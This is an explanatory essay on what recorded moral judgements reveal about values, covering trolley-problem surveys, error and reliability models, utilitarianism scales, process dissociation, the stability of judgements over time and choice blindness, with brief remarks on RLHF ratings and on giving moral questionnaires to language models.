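# What measured moral judgements can show about people's values: limits from validity, framing, conduct and Goodhart's law

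## What a recorded moral judgement is taken to show

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that some act is right, wrong, permitted or required. Researchers usually collect such verdicts by describing a situation, asking what someone ought to do in it, and storing the reply as a tick, a rating or a click. This stored reply is a *recorded judgement*. Psychologists build theories of moral thinking on recorded judgements, pollsters report them as public opinion, and AI developers train models on them. The researcher wants to learn about an *underlying value*, something the person cares about or holds to be right. The *elicitation* is the whole procedure used to get an answer, including the scenario, question, answer options, order and setting. It can cause the recorded judgement to misrepresent the underlying value in many ways.

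### One answer to the trolley problem

The best-known case is the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander must decide whether to flip a switch that would send it onto a side track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, cases in which harming one person would prevent harm to several. The philosopher Philippa Foot devised the original story, in which the trolley's driver makes the choice. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added the bystander and compared his choice with the one on the footbridge.

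Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, put these cases to 70,000 visitors to a website. Each visitor read about a man in blue standing near the tracks, saw a picture of each possible decision, and answered the question "What should the man in blue do?" Averaged across countries, 81% chose to flip the switch and 51% chose to push. In a third version, where the side track loops back and the one person's body stops the trolley, 72% chose to flip the switch.

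Now take a single visitor who clicked on the picture of the flipped switch. The natural reading is that this person values saving more lives, enough to accept a death as the price. The click is evidence of that only if:

1. the person has a view on the matter;
2. the person understands the question as the researcher meant it;
3. the person reports that view;
4. the score preserves what the person reported.

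The list roughly follows the steps people go through in answering. Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988), in *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, divided the process into interpreting the question, retrieving relevant beliefs and feelings, forming a judgement from them, and selecting a response. In one experiment they asked people about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure bill before the US Congress. Of those asked right after a block of questions on inflation, 27.5% favoured the bill, compared with 12.5% of those asked after neutral questions. Some respondents had apparently inferred from the inflation questions that the bill was meant to reduce inflation. Their answers were sincere enough, but it would be odd to call them evidence of a considered view on monetary control.

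Few people have a considered view on runaway trolleys. Some visitors may have clicked without any opinion (survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude) or formed one while looking at the pictures. Those who did have a view may have understood the question in different ways. Thomson reports that everyone she asked agreed that the driver *may* turn the trolley, but they disagreed about whether he *must*. The word "should" does not distinguish between these two views, and people who hold either one would presumably click on the same picture.

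The third condition is harder to check. People tend to trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice, and Awad and colleagues suspected that this loss of trust would matter most where people cannot easily replace lost friends. More visitors chose to flip the switch in countries where new relationships are easier to form, with a correlation of 0.67. The researchers say that people in the other countries may hold the unpopular opinion without expressing it, or that social pressure may have changed the opinion itself. The percentages would look the same in either case, although people's choices would reflect their values only in the second.

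A click does not record how sure the person was or their reasons. The 81% is also an average of country averages, so a country with a few hundred visitors counts as much as one with thousands. This weighting is reasonable for comparing cultures, but it is a poor way to estimate what most people think.

AI development relies on much the same chain of assumptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train one model to predict human ratings, then train another towards outputs that the first scores highly. According to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, this method depends on the assumptions that people have preferences about the outputs, that the rating task captures them, and that combining ratings recovers the truth when raters disagree. They think these assumptions plausibly hold when one output is clearly better than another, but are much less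 confident about ratings of harmfulness or political neutrality.

### What a person values and what is right

If the click passes on all four counts, it is good evidence of what this visitor values. Whether the man in blue should flip the switch is a separate question, but people who cite moral surveys often treat evidence of what people value as evidence of what is right.

Thomson needed people's verdicts to be evidence of what is right. Everyone she had asked about the footbridge case agreed that pushing the man would be wrong, and she set out to explain why, given that turning the trolley is permissible. She proposed that the bystander who turns the trolley makes an existing threat fall on one person instead of five, by means that violate nobody's rights, while pushing a man off a bridge violates his rights whether or not a trolley is coming. Her explanation is useful only if the verdicts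 are correct, because a theory that fits sincere but mistaken verdicts would not show what is permissible.

The verdicts are less uniform than Thomson's informal polling suggested. About half of the website's visitors would have the man in blue push. Professional philosophers are divided too. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* reports that in a 2020 poll, 63% accepted or leaned towards flipping the switch and 13% towards leaving it alone; for the footbridge, 22% favoured pushing and 56% opposed it. Most of the rest chose "other". Presumably these people know their own minds on the subject about as well as anyone does. If there is one correct answer to what a person ought to do in each case, a fair number of them are wrong, and a perfect measurement of their values would record the error. Thomson, who devised the bystander case, later changed her mind and denied that the bystander may turn the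 trolley. Her two verdicts cannot both be right, though each can be excellent evidence of what she believed at the time.

Wide agreement on a moral judgement would help show that it is correct if people had reached their verdicts separately, each by a method that tends to find the truth, as independent witnesses do. But agreement can also come from a common cause. Awad and colleagues found the same ordering in every country they studied, with flipping the switch the most acceptable and pushing the least, and they attribute it to basic cognitive processes that people everywhere share. Those processes would produce the agreement whether or not the ordering is morally correct. The universal pattern is therefore strong evidence about human psychology, but using it as evidence about ethics requires a further argument that the processes respond to something that matters morally.

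There may also be no moral facts for the second question to be about, though researchers could still study what people value. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, distinguish the fact that people judge differently from the stronger claim that what is actually moral differs between groups, and from moral scepticism, which denies that there are moral facts. In a PhilPeople poll of philosophers, 62% leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are such facts, and 26% leaned against it.

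### Value plus error

A simple model makes the possible failures easier to keep apart:

**recorded answer = value + shared error + individual error**

Shared error comes from the method of elicitation and affects everyone who answers. For example, wording that makes pushing sound brutal lowers everyone's ratings. Individual error affects one person on one occasion, as when someone misreads a line, selects the wrong answer by accident or is in a bad mood. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who watches three hours of television a day but, because his recall varies, reports two hours in one interview and four in the next.

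What counts as error depends on the researcher's question. In the television example the true value belongs to the person, so another viewer who reports watching none may differ from him without either being wrong. Chew and colleagues point out that when people label data to train a machine-learning model, the usual assumption is that the true value belongs to the item, so if two people label one sentence differently, at least one of them has made a mistake. Researchers can treat moral ratings either way. Those studying what people value would count a disagreement about the footbridge as a real difference between people, while those studying what is right would conclude that at least one person had made an error.

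*Reliability* is the share of the variation in recorded answers that comes from real differences in value. If people's values on a rating scale have a variance of 60 and individual error adds 40, the reliability is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6. Researchers often estimate it as test-retest reliability, by giving the same people the same test twice and correlating their scores. In this example, the correlation will also be 0.6 if nobody's values have changed and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated.

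Retesting people in the same way cannot reveal an error that all their answers share. If the wording raises every answer by 15 points in both tests, every average is 15 points too high, but the correlation between the tests is still 0.6, because adding a constant to every score does not change correlations.

That failure concerns *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named after. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) treats random error as a problem of reliability and systematic error as a problem of validity. Theorists disagree about what validity is. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Under the professional standards for testing, which Sun and Schwitzgebel discuss, validity depends on how well evidence supports a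 particular interpretation of the scores for a particular use. On that view, the website visitors' clicks could be valid enough for ranking the three trolley cases but not nearly valid enough for deciding what a self-driving car should do.

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative." The ratings will be consistent, but they will measure informativeness instead of helpfulness.

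### Why a larger sample does not remove shared error

Averaging tends to cancel out individual errors, because some raise the result and others lower it, but it does not remove shared errors.

Let each respondent's error have variance *s*², and let the errors of any two respondents correlate at *r*, which is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. Adding up the errors of *n* respondents gives *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing the total by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

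***s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)**

The second term shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. The first stays where it is. With independent errors the variance would be *s*²/*n*, so *n* correlated respondents do the work of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. Here is the result for a correlation of 0.1, chosen for illustration:

| Respondents | Variance of the average error | Worth this many independent respondents |
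|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.19 *s*² | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.109 *s*² | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.1009 *s*² | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.10009 *s*² | 10.0 |

If the typical error in one person's answer, *s*, is 20 points on a 100-point scale, the average of 10,000 answers with independent errors would have a typical error of 0.2 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the figure is 6.3 points, about the same as for ten people with independent errors. The survey's own data can't reveal this problem, because the shared error affects everyone's answers equally and adds nothing to their spread. A margin of error calculated from that spread will be far too small.

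*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and notes that the upper limit on that number tends to be low. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of a panel of twelve evaluators whose biases correlate at 0.9. The panel is much more consistent than a single member, with 0.29 of the random noise, but it is nearly as biased, because it removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

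Varying how the question is asked does help. Suppose a researcher writes ten versions of the question and gives each to 1,000 people, and the error shared by answers to one version is unrelated to the errors in the others. If the correlation within each version is the same as before, the 10,000 respondents provide about as much information as 99 independent ones. Errors common to all ten versions remain, such as any that come from asking about imaginary trolley cases.

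Some conclusions survive shared error. A shift that affects all three trolley cases equally cannot change their order, so the ranking that Awad and colleagues found is safer than the 81%. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) cautions that the ceiling on averages does not carry over directly to majority votes. If all respondents copy a single common signal one time in ten and otherwise answer independently, any two answers correlate at 0.1, yet in nine cases out of ten a large crowd's majority is as dependable as if there were no correlation. Shared error changes a majority verdict only if it carries the count past one half. A shift of six points against sacrifice would leave a 75% majority in favour of flipping the switch, but would turn the 51% majority for pushing into a 45% minority.

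### Framing, conduct and Goodhart's law

One common source of shared error is the *framing effect*, a change in judgement caused by presenting the same morally relevant facts differently. The error is shared because each version influences all its readers in the same direction. In a standard example that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, people choose differently when they read of a "90% survival rate" than when they read of a "10% mortality rate".

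A person's *stated standard* is what they say is right or say they would do. Their *revealed standard* is what an observer infers from their actions when the choice has consequences. A visitor who clicks on the picture of the push has stated a judgement about a man in blue, without consequences for anyone, and might behave quite differently on a real bridge.

*Goodhart's law* is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking the goal once people use it as a target. Moral ratings are a *proxy*, a quantity measured in place of the one that matters, so anyone who rewards high ratings also rewards errors that raise them. Even just picking the top score has some of this effect because, as Arbuzov notes, the winner among equally good options is the one with the largest error in its favour.

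## Whether moral tests measure the traits they are named after

Psychologists usually give each participant several dilemmas and count how often that person accepts the sacrifice. Many studies report this count as a measure of "utilitarian" tendencies. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Researchers usually contrast it with deontology, which holds that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would do more good. A utilitarian would normally say that pushing the man off the footbridge is right, but someone who just minds killing less than most people do would give the same answer.

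### Sacrifice and concern for everyone's good

Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether these answers deserve the label "utilitarian" by examining which other attitudes and choices go with them. They ran four online studies of American adults, using dilemmas about killing at close quarters, such as the footbridge. One group also rated cases of business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses, and completed a questionnaire on primary psychopathy, a callous and self-serving outlook that varies among ordinary people. Another group imagined receiving a $100 bonus and chose how much of it to give anonymously to a charity for people in the developing world. This group also rated how close they felt to people everywhere and how much they agreed with egoism. A third group answered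 questions about real duties, such as whether well-off Westerners should help people in poor countries.

| Measure | Participants | Correlation with accepting the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Primary psychopathy | 194 | 0.29 |
| Leniency about business misconduct | 194 | 0.25 |
| Belief that only self-interested acts are rational | 283 | 0.16 |
| Identification with all humanity | 283 | −0.10 |
| Size of the imagined donation | 283 | −0.12 |
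| Belief in duties to distant strangers and future generations | 190 | 0.01 |

If accepting the sacrifice reflected impartial concern for everyone's good, the last three correlations should be clearly positive. Controlling for psychopathy only moved the correlation with donations to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, so there is no sign that a few callous participants were hiding a positive link among everyone else.

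Someone with strong utilitarian leanings could still think that foreign aid doesn't work. So for the final study, with 232 participants, the researchers wrote seven stories in which it was explicit that the impartial choice would do more good, such as giving to a charity that saves more lives abroad instead of one that saves a single life at home. Ratings of how wrong it would be to sacrifice one person had a correlation of −0.04 with ratings of how wrong it would be to pass up the greater good in these stories. A factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers tend to rise and fall together, put the sacrificial dilemmas in a separate group.

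Studies of this size can miss a true correlation of 0.1, but they would rarely find a correlation near zero if the true one were 0.3. The results are therefore good evidence against a strong link between accepting the sacrifice and impartial concern, but weaker evidence that an antisocial outlook drives the answers. With a correlation of 0.29, psychopathy scores account for about 8% of the variation in answers, and the third study, with 190 participants, found essentially no correlation (−0.05).

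Defenders of the usual label replied that it was never meant to describe a person's motives. Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018), in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*, call a judgement "utilitarian" if it favours the greater good, whatever the person's reasons. They also found that philosophers who identify as utilitarians or consequentialists (who judge acts by their consequences) were especially likely to endorse the sacrifice.

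The finding about philosophers gives the test only limited support. As The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* points out, other people who endorse the sacrifice may not hold the same philosophy. Suppose that 5% of people are utilitarians and that all of them would push the man. About half of the website visitors in Awad and colleagues' study chose to push, so only about one in ten of those would be a utilitarian. The label "utilitarian" is harmless as a description of an answer, but misleading when researchers use it to draw conclusions about how utilitarians think.

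### Two traits under one name

*Sidetracked by trolleys* argues that the dilemmas leave out the core of utilitarianism, which is the aim of doing the most good for everyone. Utilitarians reject a rule against killing as a consequence of that aim, but an egoist can reject the same rule for opposite reasons. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) built a questionnaire to measure the aim and the rejection of the rule separately. They began with 94 statements, took advice from eleven moral philosophers of differing views, gave 77 statements to 960 people, and kept nine. The result is the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, on which people rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7.

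Five of the statements concern *impartial beneficence*, for example that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one. The other four concern *instrumental harm*, for example that torturing an innocent person is permissible if it would prevent a bomb from killing hundreds. If a single utilitarian trait explained both sets of answers, people who scored high on one part would tend to score high on the other. The correlation between the two parts was 0.04 among the 960 people and 0.14 in a new sample of 282. Among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy, it was 0.75.

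The philosophers presumably hold both sets of views because they have a theory that connects them. For most other people, the total score is hard to interpret. A middling total could come from someone who would give away a kidney and never harm an innocent person, or from someone with the reverse attitudes. Few people come close to accepting the full theory, as only about 4% of the smaller sample averaged 5 or more.

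The two parts correlated with other judgements mostly as their names suggest. Impartial beneficence had a correlation of 0.50 with choosing the greater good in stories like those from the 2015 studies, compared with 0.07 for instrumental harm. But people high in impartial beneficence were also somewhat more willing to accept the sacrifice in trolley-style dilemmas, with a correlation of 0.21, which does not fit well with the earlier results. Kahane and colleagues suggest that the wording may be responsible, since the earlier dilemmas asked what "you" should do and the later ones asked about a third person. If they are right, the earlier finding was partly a result of how the question was worded.

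The scale also covers less than its name implies. Utilitarians also reject absolute rules against lying and promise-breaking, and the original pool included statements about both. The researchers dropped these statements, partly because they fitted the statistical model poorly and partly because few people, utilitarian or not, think lying is always wrong. Both reasons are sensible, but the final scale tests only two of the attitudes that utilitarianism involves.

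### Separating the reasons for an answer

A standard dilemma sets the wish to avoid harming someone against the wish for a better outcome, so one answer cannot show how strong each wish is. *Deontological and utilitarian inclinations in moral decision making* (Conway and Gawronski, 2013) brought *process dissociation*, a method from memory research, to moral dilemmas. The method estimates the strength of each wish separately by adding cases in which both favour the same choice.

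*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) gives the example of a driver about to hit a mother and her child. In the conflicting version, the driver can save them only by swerving into an old woman. In the matching version, the only place to swerve is full of children, so swerving would both cause harm and make the outcome worse. Participants typically answer ten pairs of this kind.

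The model treats each answer as the result of two steps:

1. With probability *U*, the person goes by the outcome. They accept the harm in the conflicting version and reject it in the matching one.
2. Otherwise, with probability *D*, they reject the harm in either version. If neither tendency operates, they accept it.

This gives two equations:

P(reject, matching) = *U* + (1 − *U*)*D*

P(reject, conflicting) = (1 − *U*)*D*

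*U* is the share of matching cases in which a person rejects the harm, minus the share of conflicting cases in which they reject it. *D* is the share for conflicting cases divided by (1 − *U*). Someone who rejects the harm in nine of ten matching cases and six of ten conflicting ones has *U* = 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and *D* = 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

A second person might reject the harm six times out of ten in both versions. The standard test gives both people the same "utilitarian" score, because both accept the sacrifice in 40% of the conflicting cases. Process dissociation gives the second person a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.6. The *U* is 0 because this person accepts the harm just as often when it achieves nothing.

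In the dispute about psychopathy, Conway and colleagues reproduced many of the 2015 correlations with the standard score. They then used process dissociation and found that antisocial traits go with a lower *D* but not a higher *U*, so callous people accept the sacrifice more often because they object less to the harm, not because they care more about reducing deaths. This supports the complaint that the standard score mixes different things. Ordinary people could still accept a sacrifice because they want fewer deaths.

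Experiments give some reason to treat *U* and *D* as separate. Conway and Gawronski found that giving people a second mental task lowered *U* and left *D* unchanged, while a manipulation designed to increase empathy raised only *D*. Ludwig and colleagues report an average correlation of only 0.10 between the two across 40 studies.

It is less clear what each number measures. A high *D* could come from revulsion or from a considered moral rule. *D* can't simply reflect a rule against ever killing, because it depends on who dies. *Is it fair to kill one to save five* (Conway et al., 2024) varied whether the person to be sacrificed had endangered the others, for example by starting a fire for fun. *D* was lower for guilty victims, and *U* did not change. Ludwig and colleagues found that *U* fell when the harm was a means of saving people and when the agent caused it directly, although the numbers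 of lives at stake should matter just as much in those cases.

The estimates are also rough for any one person. If the answers are independent draws at the rates in the example, an estimate of 0.3 for *U* based on ten cases of each kind has a standard error of about 0.18. Averages over hundreds of people are much more precise, so the method is better suited to comparing groups than to assessing individuals.

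### Reluctance to act

In all of these dilemmas, rejecting the harm means doing nothing. Someone who dislikes intervening would get a high *D* without having any view about killing. To address this, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the *CNI model* in 2017, with separate parameters for sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for inaction (*I*). They added dilemmas in which a norm calls for action, such as stopping a colleague from torturing a suspect.

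The link to process dissociation is easy to work out. As *Chronic Stress and Moral Decision-Making* sets it out, process dissociation uses only the dilemmas in which a norm forbids acting. For those cases, *C* plays the role of *U*, and:

***D* = *N* + (1 − *N*)*I***

A *D* of 0.86 could therefore come from an *N* of 0.86 with no preference for inaction, or from an *I* of 0.86 with no regard for norms. The new dilemmas distinguish the two cases. If *C* is 0.3 and both the norm and the consequences favour acting, the person who follows norms would always act, while the person who prefers inaction would do nothing 60% of the time.

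A researcher using the model reported on Minds Online that psychopaths were less sensitive to both norms and consequences, and more willing to act regardless of either. On that evidence, it is wrong to call their answers utilitarian, because utilitarians judge acts by their consequences. The researcher conceded that there were too few dilemmas to fit the model to individuals, which is a serious drawback for a test of personal traits.

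The psychologists Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin criticized the model in 2020. They argued that reluctance to cause harm by acting is part of why people give deontological answers, so treating it as a separate bias removes something the test should measure. They also found that participants often disagreed with the researchers about which option a norm supported or which would have better consequences. A driver who doubts that swerving would save the child might refuse to swerve on utilitarian grounds, and the refusal would lower the model's estimate of *C*.

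Gawronski and colleagues replied that Baron and Goodwin had confused a pattern in people's answers with the mental process that explains it, and that their reanalyses had not used the CNI model. The reply partly answers the first objection, since a preference for inaction across all kinds of dilemma is worth measuring whatever one calls it. The second objection is harder to dismiss, because researchers would have to ask participants what they believed would happen and could not infer it from a more elaborate model.

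### Whether an item means the same to different groups

A test that works well in one group may still be unfit for comparing two. *Measurement invariance* is the requirement that people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. A common model for a single item is:

**answer = starting point + slope × trait + error**

The slope is how strongly the answer responds to the trait. To test for invariance, researchers fit the model with separate slopes and starting points for each group, then force them to be equal across groups and see whether the fit gets much worse. Equal slopes are enough to compare how the trait relates to other things in each group, but comparing the groups' averages also requires equal starting points.

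The Oxford scale includes the statement that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't really need if it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. A rich respondent may think of a second home and a poor one of a small emergency fund. Keeping the emergency fund is easier to defend, so the poor respondent may agree less. If this lowers poor respondents' answers by 0.8 at any given level of impartiality, their average answer will be 0.8 lower than rich respondents' even if both groups are equally impartial.

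The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which researchers use to compare the moral concerns of political groups and countries, originally had a single score for fairness. When Mohammad Atari and colleagues revised it in 2023, using data from 25 populations, they divided fairness into equality and proportionality (the idea that people should get what they have earned). Sun and Schwitzgebel report that, in terms of American-style political labels, liberals care relatively more about equality and conservatives about proportionality. Two people could therefore get the same fairness score on the original version while disagreeing about who should get what. Splitting the score removes that ambiguity, but each new item still has to pass the test of invariance in the groups being compared.

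Similar averages in two populations don't show that a test measures the same trait in both. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which 15,420 people in ten Latin American countries took the Oxford scale in Spanish. They averaged 3.88 on impartial beneficence and 3.38 on instrumental harm, close to the 3.65 and 3.31 of the original online sample. This is reassuring about the translation, but a difference in how people read the items could have cancelled out a real difference in values.

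These questionnaires are much harder to interpret when language models answer them. Marraffini and colleagues gave the Oxford scale to 15 models from 2023 and 2024, and most of them endorsed impartial beneficence and rejected instrumental harm more strongly than people do. Replies varied with the format of the answer options, so the researchers averaged over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and asked each question ten times per version. They still discarded 5 of 30 measurements as too inconsistent. The scale's two parts summarise differences between people, which account for most of the spread in a human sample. The spread in a model's 540 replies comes from rewording and random sampling, so the evidence that the scale is valid for humans does not automatically apply to models. Some items also lose their point, because a person who agrees that we should give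 up a kidney accepts a personal sacrifice that a model cannot make. The scores describe what a model tends to endorse in text, and showing that they reflect a stable disposition would take separate evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

### Measuring overall moral goodness

A test of how good a person is overall should have even more problems than a nine-item scale for one moral theory. Sun and Schwitzgebel conclude that nobody is likely to succeed in building such a "moralometer". One obstacle, which arises before any data are collected, is that there may be no correct way to weight different virtues. If one person is stingy but fair and another is generous but plays favourites, their ranking depends on how much weight the test gives to each virtue. Extreme cases are still easy to rank (Stalin was worse than Martin Luther King), but most people a test would compare are much closer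 together.

The simplest way to measure a moral trait is to ask people about themselves. They know more than anyone else about their own motives and private conduct, but they also have the most reason to think well of themselves. In a study that Sun and Schwitzgebel cite, prisoners rated themselves above the average member of the community on every prosocial trait except obeying the law. Exaggeration wouldn't change how people rank if everyone exaggerated equally, but the amount may depend on the trait being measured. A conscientious person may notice failings that a careless one overlooks, and could therefore end up with a lower score.

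Friends and colleagues have less at stake, though each sees only part of a person's life. The ideal informant would know the person well without liking them much, but such people are hard to recruit. Participants tend to nominate informants who think highly of them, and informants' ratings are on average even more flattering than self-ratings. Combining ratings from a friend, a partner and a co-worker helps fill the gaps in what each one sees, but does less to correct the flattery, which all three may share.

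Observed behaviour avoids both kinds of flattery, but researchers still have to interpret it. Many vegetarians avoid meat mainly for their health. In one study of online workers who could keep a bonus or donate it, 47% gave financial need as their main reason for keeping it, so it would be a mistake to score them as selfish. The most revealing acts, such as rescuing a stranger, are too rare to distinguish between ordinary people, while common wrongs, such as cheating on a spouse, happen in private. Small acts in a laboratory are easy to record, but a handful of them is weak evidence of a person's honesty, kindness and fairness across a whole life.

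Genetic markers and brain scans are harder to fake, but Sun and Schwitzgebel consider all existing biological measures too indirect or too noisy to support conclusions about an individual's morality. Even with better instruments, researchers would need some other measure of goodness to find out which biological differences mattered.

Narrower tests avoid some of these problems. There is less room for disagreement about what compassion is than about what goodness is, and a study of whether a philosophy course leads students to eat less meat needs only a record of what they eat. Self-ratings are good evidence of how moral people believe they are. Each of these measures can be valid for what it is named after, as long as nobody reports the result as a finding about who is a better person.

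## Whether people have a stable view before they are asked

Many people hold a view on abortion or the death penalty long before a researcher asks about it, and they answer by recalling that view. Someone who has never considered the issue may form a view on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Psychologists call this a *constructed preference*. Others don't have a view and don't form one when asked, so any answer they give is a *non-attitude*.

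The classic evidence for non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, he found correlations on several issues so low that many people seemed to have answered almost at random. People may do this to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later survey researchers found that adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

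The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in a 1995 paper that people construct their preferences when asked, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than consulting a complete ranking of their options. One sign of this is that people sometimes choose A over B but rate B higher on a numerical scale. Someone with a settled ranking would put them in the same order either way. A constructed preference still shows which considerations a person finds important once they come to mind.

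Asking only once cannot reveal where an answer came from, but asking again can help:

| Source of the answer | Same question, some time later | Same question, with other considerations in mind |
|---|---|---|
| A view recalled from memory | Same answer, unless the person has found a reason to change it | Same answer |
| A view constructed while answering | Same answer if the same considerations come to mind | Answer shifts towards whatever is now prominent |
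| No view | Answer unrelated to the first | Answer unrelated to the first |

Asking the same question a third time helps to separate people with no view from people who have changed their minds. Suppose some respondents choose between two answers at random each time, and everyone else always gives the same answer. About half of the random responders will switch answers between the first and second rounds, and about half of those who switched will switch back in the third. People who changed their minds for a good reason should usually keep their new answer.

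### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. Participants rated whether the agent should make the sacrifice on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with 4 meaning "Neither". The researchers changed the characters' names between rounds to make the stories harder to recognise.

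| Dilemma | Correlation between rounds | Changed their rating | Crossed the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting a shark towards one swimmer | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Diverting poison gas towards one worker | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Pushing a man off a footbridge | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Killing a patient for his organs | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
| Killing a fellow hostage so the others can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
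| Smothering a baby to keep a group hidden | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Overall | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The last column matters most, because it counts people who said one week that the agent should act and the other week that the agent should not. The average crossing was 3.56 points, so few of these changes can have been small slips around the middle of the scale. The correlations are a less direct guide, because a correlation measures how well people keep their places relative to one another and tends to be low when they all start close together. The organ case had the fewest crossings but a below-average correlation, probably because most people firmly rejected the killing.

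Crossings were spread widely, with 54% of participants crossing the midpoint on at least one dilemma. If everyone had the same chance of crossing on a given dilemma, the rates in the table imply that 59% would have done so. A model in which some people toss a coin on every dilemma and the rest never cross fits much less well. To produce a crossing rate of 14%, 28% of people would have to be coin-tossers, so at most 28% could cross even once.

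In the third round, 241 people answered again after another week. Those who had crossed the midpoint on a dilemma between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of crossing it again, back to their original side, as those who had not. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the changes generally did not last, which is a little too strong. Since 12% of answers crossed between the second and third rounds, those odds imply that roughly a third of the earlier crossers went back, while about 9% of the others crossed. A third is too many if most people had changed their minds for good, but fewer than the half expected if they were answering at random. Many participants may have had a weak leaning on a particular case, which a mood or a passing thought could tip either way.

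Other evidence also suggests that reasons played a small part. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change. About 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for 19% of the crossings between the first two rounds. People are not very good at reporting why their judgements change, but if reasons explained most of the crossings, these participants should have accounted for a larger share.

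Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgements about sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to individual items on two general moral questionnaires, one of them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Rehren had expected the judgements to be unusually unstable, as one might, since the dilemmas are hard by design.

Answers to that questionnaire change even within half an hour. Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, had students complete it six times in one sitting, using a slider, and analysed the answers of 66 of them. A student's answers about harm and fairness tended to shift together from one round to the next, as did the answers about loyalty, authority and purity. If the changes had come only from careless use of the slider, answers on different topics should have varied independently. The pattern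 would be expected if different considerations came to mind each time, although the shifts were small compared with the differences between students.

*Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer and colleagues, 2017), a more reassuring study, asked 122 adults about sacrificial dilemmas in two sessions. According to Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, it used five yes-or-no questions, the sessions were at least eight days apart, and the correlation was again 0.66. Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over all five dilemmas, whereas the 0.66 in the later study is an average of correlations for single dilemmas. Errors partly cancel when answers are averaged, so the correlation for single answers in the earlier study was probably below 0.66.

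Helzer and colleagues also had two larger groups, of 130 and 327 people, make 32 judgements each across eight contexts known to affect how readily people accept a sacrifice. People kept their places relative to one another, and the combined scores were almost perfectly consistent. Averaging can achieve this even when single answers are shaky. If each person gives *k* answers and any two of them correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average is:

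***kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)**

A test with 32 answers has a reliability of 0.93 even if the average correlation between answers is only 0.3. People can therefore have a lasting tendency to accept or reject sacrifices without having a lasting verdict on the footbridge dilemma. A psychologist who wants to rank people can rely on that tendency if the test is long. A study that used a single dilemma would classify about one person in seven differently a week later, at the rates Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found. Philosophers who test a theory against verdicts on particular cases have a similar problem if those verdicts change from week to week.

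### Defending an answer one did not give

Experiments on *choice blindness* cast doubt on whether people's explanations for an answer show that they held that view before they were asked. In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they had not made.

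Johansson, Lars Hall and Thomas Strandberg extended the method to moral attitudes in 2012, using a paper survey that secretly reversed some statements after people had rated them. Someone who had agreed with a statement then appeared to have agreed with its opposite. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that people noticed between a third and a half of these reversals at the time, and that some then defended the reversed position on contested issues. In a later experiment, reversing people's political answers also shifted how they intended to vote. Explaining an answer can apparently help create the view that the answer is supposed to reflect.

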